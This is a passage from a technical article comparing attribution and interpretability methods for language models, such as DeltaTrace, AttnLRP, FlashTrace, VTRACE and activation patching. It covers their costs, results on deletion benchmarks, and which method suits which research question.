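| | Credit to the value | Credit to the weight | Total |
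|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the original run | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 2.4 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.6 |

Because every operation preserves the total, the signed scores of the input tokens add up exactly to the measured difference. Each score still depends on two conventions, the equal split and the choice of replacement token, and may differ from the effect of masking that token alone. This can be an advantage, for example when two clues are redundant. Masking either one alone does nothing, but DeltaTrace would still give each about half the credit.

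The published version scores only input tokens, but its backward pass produces an average slope for every activation. Multiplying these slopes by the change in a hidden state could therefore give a score for that state. By the same conservation rule, the scores of all the states after a given layer should add up to the same total. This extension would suit the search for influential states well, but it needs testing.

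### Output and cost

| Method | What it scores | Signed | Passes through the model | Memory as the text grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Edges | No | One forward | Quadratic if stored in full |
| Edge scores | Edges | Yes, before absolute values | One forward, one backward per target | Quadratic if stored, linear if recomputed in blocks |
| Information Flow Routes | Edges and hidden states | No | One forward | Quadratic if every edge is stored |
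| AttnLRP | Input tokens and hidden states | Yes | One forward, one backward per target | 87 GB at about 3,000 tokens in one test |
| FlashTrace | Input tokens | No | Forward only, with one tracing round per hop | 21.5 GB where DeltaTrace used 18.8 GB |
| DeltaTrace | Input tokens | Yes | Two forward, one backward | Linear |
| Activation patching | Hidden states | Yes | One to save the states, then one per state tested | Linear |

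Liang and colleagues measured the memory used by FlashTrace and DeltaTrace on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B. The model itself accounts for about 16 GB of each figure, so the relative difference in extra memory is larger than the totals suggest. DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total, and FlashTrace with one hop took 12.2. Although DeltaTrace's memory use is linear, its computation is not, because it still has to process every pair of tokens in the attention layers.

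Patching also needs a suitable second prompt, which can be hard to write. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used Information Flow Routes partly because it doesn't need a second prompt. But the method tended to find larger sets of components, many of them generic. Without a contrasting prompt, components that handle grammar or formatting count as much as those specific to the behavior being studied.

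### Deletion tests on Qwen3-8B

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples. Their main measure, RISE, tests whether the top-ranked tokens support the response. They masked the prompt tokens in 20 steps, highest-ranked first, and recorded the response's log-probability after each step. They then rescaled the log-probabilities so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0. RISE is the area under this curve, so lower is better. A steady decline gives 0.5, while a drop to near zero in the first few steps gives a value close to 0.

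MATH contains mathematics problems, and HotpotQA and MoreHopQA require combining several facts. The other tasks contain facts hidden among distractors. In MV-V8, the model must retrieve eight values stored under one key, and in the MQ tasks it must retrieve the values of two, four or eight different keys.

| Task | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
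| MATH | 0.3537 | 0.3684 | 0.3487 | 0.2321 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.1455 | 0.2857 | 0.1281 | 0.0703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0745 | 0.1548 | 0.0331 | 0.0275 |
| MV-V8 | 0.2051 | 0.2852 | 0.1828 | 0.1159 |
| MQ-Q2 | 0.0747 | 0.1955 | 0.0682 | 0.0723 |
| MQ-Q4 | 0.1147 | 0.2628 | 0.1134 | 0.1448 |
| MQ-Q8 | 0.3709 | 0.3766 | 0.3519 | 0.4286 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks. It lost on the three MQ tasks, where its gap to FlashTrace widened with the number of keys. On MQ-Q8, Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP also beat it.

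The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace particularly well, because it masks tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run, and the test's final step is identical to that run. Masking with other words, or with text from another prompt, would make the test more independent.

A second measure avoids this problem because it counts how many of the annotated facts appear among the top-ranked tokens. DeltaTrace did best on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, including the three MQ tasks. On MQ-Q8, its top 10% of tokens contained 13.6% of the evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. Yet masking DeltaTrace's top tokens hurt the response less. Perhaps the response also depended heavily on words outside the annotated facts, such as the keys named in the question.

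AttnLRP's results also depend on the measure. On HotpotQA it had the worst RISE of the seven methods, but it found all the supporting facts for 42 of the 48 questions, compared with 41 each for DeltaTrace and Information Flow Routes and 36 for FlashTrace. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on whether the goal is to find the relevant passage or to identify the words the model needs.

Both measures rank input tokens, so they can't show which method best locates hidden states. The comparison also leaves out attention times gradient, as does the vision-language benchmark of Yuan and colleagues. Tests of that score by Serrano and Smith and by Liu, Li and colleagues relied largely on older text classifiers, so they don't settle how it would compare with these newer methods. The 1,243 examples are public, so one could rank input tokens by outflow and run that ranking through the same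 tests.

Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, which uses a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention in some layers. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. Edge scores can't cover such a model fully, because the recurrent layers have no softmax attention weights to multiply by a gradient.

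### Images and many weak routes

Tracing influence is harder in models that read images, because text tokens tend to get higher scores than image tokens, and evidence from an image may reach the answer through many words of the reasoning, each carrying only a little. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct contribution to the answer, 51st along the strongest single route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes.

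Their method, VTRACE, first scores the direct contribution between every pair of tokens. It subtracts the average value vector for that type of input, image or text, so that only what distinguishes a token counts. It then adds up routes of every length and gives each token the score

score = (1 + total inflow) × outflow to the response

VTRACE gives high scores to tokens that both collect information and pass it on, which is close to what one looks for in an influential hidden state. But it averages the direct contributions over layers before it builds the routes, so, as with FlowTracer, the result is a ranking of tokens, and some routes may run through layers in an impossible order. VTRACE also masks the image, the text and then both, and rescales the image scores to match the measured effects.

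On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's deletion scores for image and text tokens together were on average 18% lower than those of the best earlier method. Most of the improvement came from following indirect routes. Leaving these out raised the average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273, while leaving out either the subtraction or the rescaling raised it only to 0.200.

Which of the older methods did better again depended on the task. On MMStar, one of the six benchmarks, AttnLRP ranked image patches better than FlashTrace (0.384 against 0.394, where lower is better), but FlashTrace did better when image and text tokens were ranked together (0.204 against 0.219). These figures aren't comparable with the Qwen3-8B results, because the visual test blurs image regions and uses a different token to mask text.

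### Reading the reasoning for important steps

Judging which steps mattered by reading a written chain of reasoning, instead of using these methods, can mislead. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They measured a step's importance by having a model continue its solution 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it, then comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences both proposed looking for a mistake. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

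Only 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's ordinary solutions to one set of mathematics problems changed the chance by more than 10 points. Language models asked to pick out these steps from the text did poorly, and models trained for the task did better, but mainly on wrong solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions and only 8% to 16% in right ones. Estimates from half of the continuations, a rough upper limit, reached just over 60% and 72%, respectively. Some of the success on wrong solutions may have been easy, because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

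Du and colleagues also criticise saliency and graph methods for lacking causal evidence, but they didn't test any, so we don't know whether edge scores would pick out these steps better than a reader would. The one related result is discouraging, because Bogdan and colleagues' receiver-head scores were only weakly related to a sentence's effect on later ones.

Resampling and blocking also measure different things. Suppose a step calculates that 12 + 24 = 36 and the answer depends on the 36. A capable model would reach 36 from almost any starting point, so the step has an importance near zero by Du and colleagues' measure. Yet blocking the hidden states that hold the 36 could ruin the rest of the solution. A state can therefore have a high edge score and pass every intervention test even though its sentence made no difference to the model's chances of success. Resampling also requires the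 most computation of these options, since a 100-step solution needs about 5,000 continuations.

### Matching the method to the question

Zhang and colleagues treat measures of size (such as attention weights) as a first screening, gradients as a fast estimate of causal effects, and patching as the standard of proof. The last column of the table follows this principle.

| Question | Method to start with | How to check the result |
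|---|---|---|
| Which hidden states collect information and pass it on? | Inflow and outflow from edge scores | Block the links in and out, then patch the state |
| Which links helped or hurt one answer? | Signed edge scores | Cut each link with the other weights fixed |
| Which states matter in a short prompt? | Patching every state | Patch in the opposite direction |
| Which route did the information take, including through MLP blocks? | Information Flow Routes | Block the route one stage at a time |
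| Which prompt words support or oppose a long response? | DeltaTrace | Mask them with a different replacement |
| Which image regions support the answer? | VTRACE | Blur them and measure the response again |
| Which reasoning tokens link the question to the answer? | FlowTracer, from Dong and colleagues | Block them and matched controls |
| Where does a long solution lose touch with the question? | Step-Saliency, from Xu and colleagues | Restore attention in those layers only |
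| Which step changed the chance of reaching the answer? | Resampling, as in Du and colleagues | Repeat with new continuations |
| Which tokens need attention adjusted while the model writes? | Raw attention without the first token | Compare with edge scores on a sample |
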